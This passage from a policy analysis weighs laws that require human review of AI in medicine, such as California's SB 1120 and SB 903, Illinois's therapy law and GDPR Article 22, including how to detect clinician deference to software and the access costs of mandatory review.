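It isn't clear how far courts will extend the ruling to medicine. The ruling sets no numerical threshold for "draws strongly", and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove dependence. If doctors agree with software in 97% of cases, they may be copying it, or both may usually be right. A hospital could find out by recording doctors' judgements for a sample of patients before they see the software's prediction. The software was probably making their decisions if agreement rose from 60% before they saw the prediction to 97% afterwards, but probably not if it rose only from 95% to 97%.

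Rights to contest a decision are easy to audit, because regulators can count the challenges, how long each took and how many succeeded. They also keep someone answerable for the decision better than a signature does, provided whoever hears the challenge can change the result. But they help only people who use them. Most of the nursing-facility denials in the American inspector general's report went unchallenged, and a patient with a brain injury may not know there was a decision to contest.

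| What the law asks of a person | Examples | What an inspector can check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be present | Illinois's therapy law, China's prescribing rules | Who conducts the session or issues the prescription | She repeats what the software suggests |
| Be able to judge | AB 1979, Article 14 of the AI Act | Workload, training and controls for overriding | She never uses the ability |
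| Make the decision | SB 1120, SB 815 | Whether she opened the file, and for how long | She defers to the software or her employer |
| Explain it | France's bioethics law | What the clinic told the patient | She can explain the result but not change it |
| Hear a challenge | Article 22 of the GDPR | Number, speed and results of challenges | Few patients complain |

California's SB 1120 comes closest to keeping someone answerable before a patient is harmed, because a doctor who has considered the patient's history and circumstances can at least give reasons for denying coverage. A right to contest the denial would strengthen the law, and California already lets patients seek an independent medical review of many denials.

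### Whether mandatory review reduces access

The main objection to these laws is that they use up clinicians' scarce time. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, says that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Padilla's office saw this as a reason for SB 903, because the shortage leads people to turn to chatbots. The California Hospital Association argued that the bill would restrict screening tools that direct patients to the right care. Even the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 1979* (2026), accepted that AI could expand access in remote or underserved areas.

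Suppose a clinic uses software to screen 1,000 people a month for depression. If a therapist spent two minutes approving each result, she would spend about 33 hours a month, enough time for 40 therapy sessions of 50 minutes. Losing those sessions would harm the patients who would have had them, so the review would need to prevent something serious to be justified.

It might do so if the clinic reviewed fewer results. Suppose the software refers 700 people to a therapist and turns 300 away. A mistaken refusal could leave a suicidal person without help, while a mistaken referral wastes an appointment. Reviewing only the 300 refusals would take ten hours, the time needed for 12 therapy sessions. SB 1120 already works roughly this way. It restricts software that denies care but lets an insurer approve treatment automatically. A narrower version of SB 903 could do the same for screening.

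This would not help with laws that require a licensed person to be present, which probably reduce access the most. Even if the wait for a therapist in Illinois is three months, a company cannot legally offer a therapy chatbot in the meantime, however well it performs in trials. People can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot about their grief, because its maker doesn't offer it as therapy. The ban may therefore move some of them from chatbots designed and tested for distressed people to chatbots that were not. Whether that is better or worse than Utah's approach depends on how safe the specialised chatbots are, which is harder to learn in a state that bans them.
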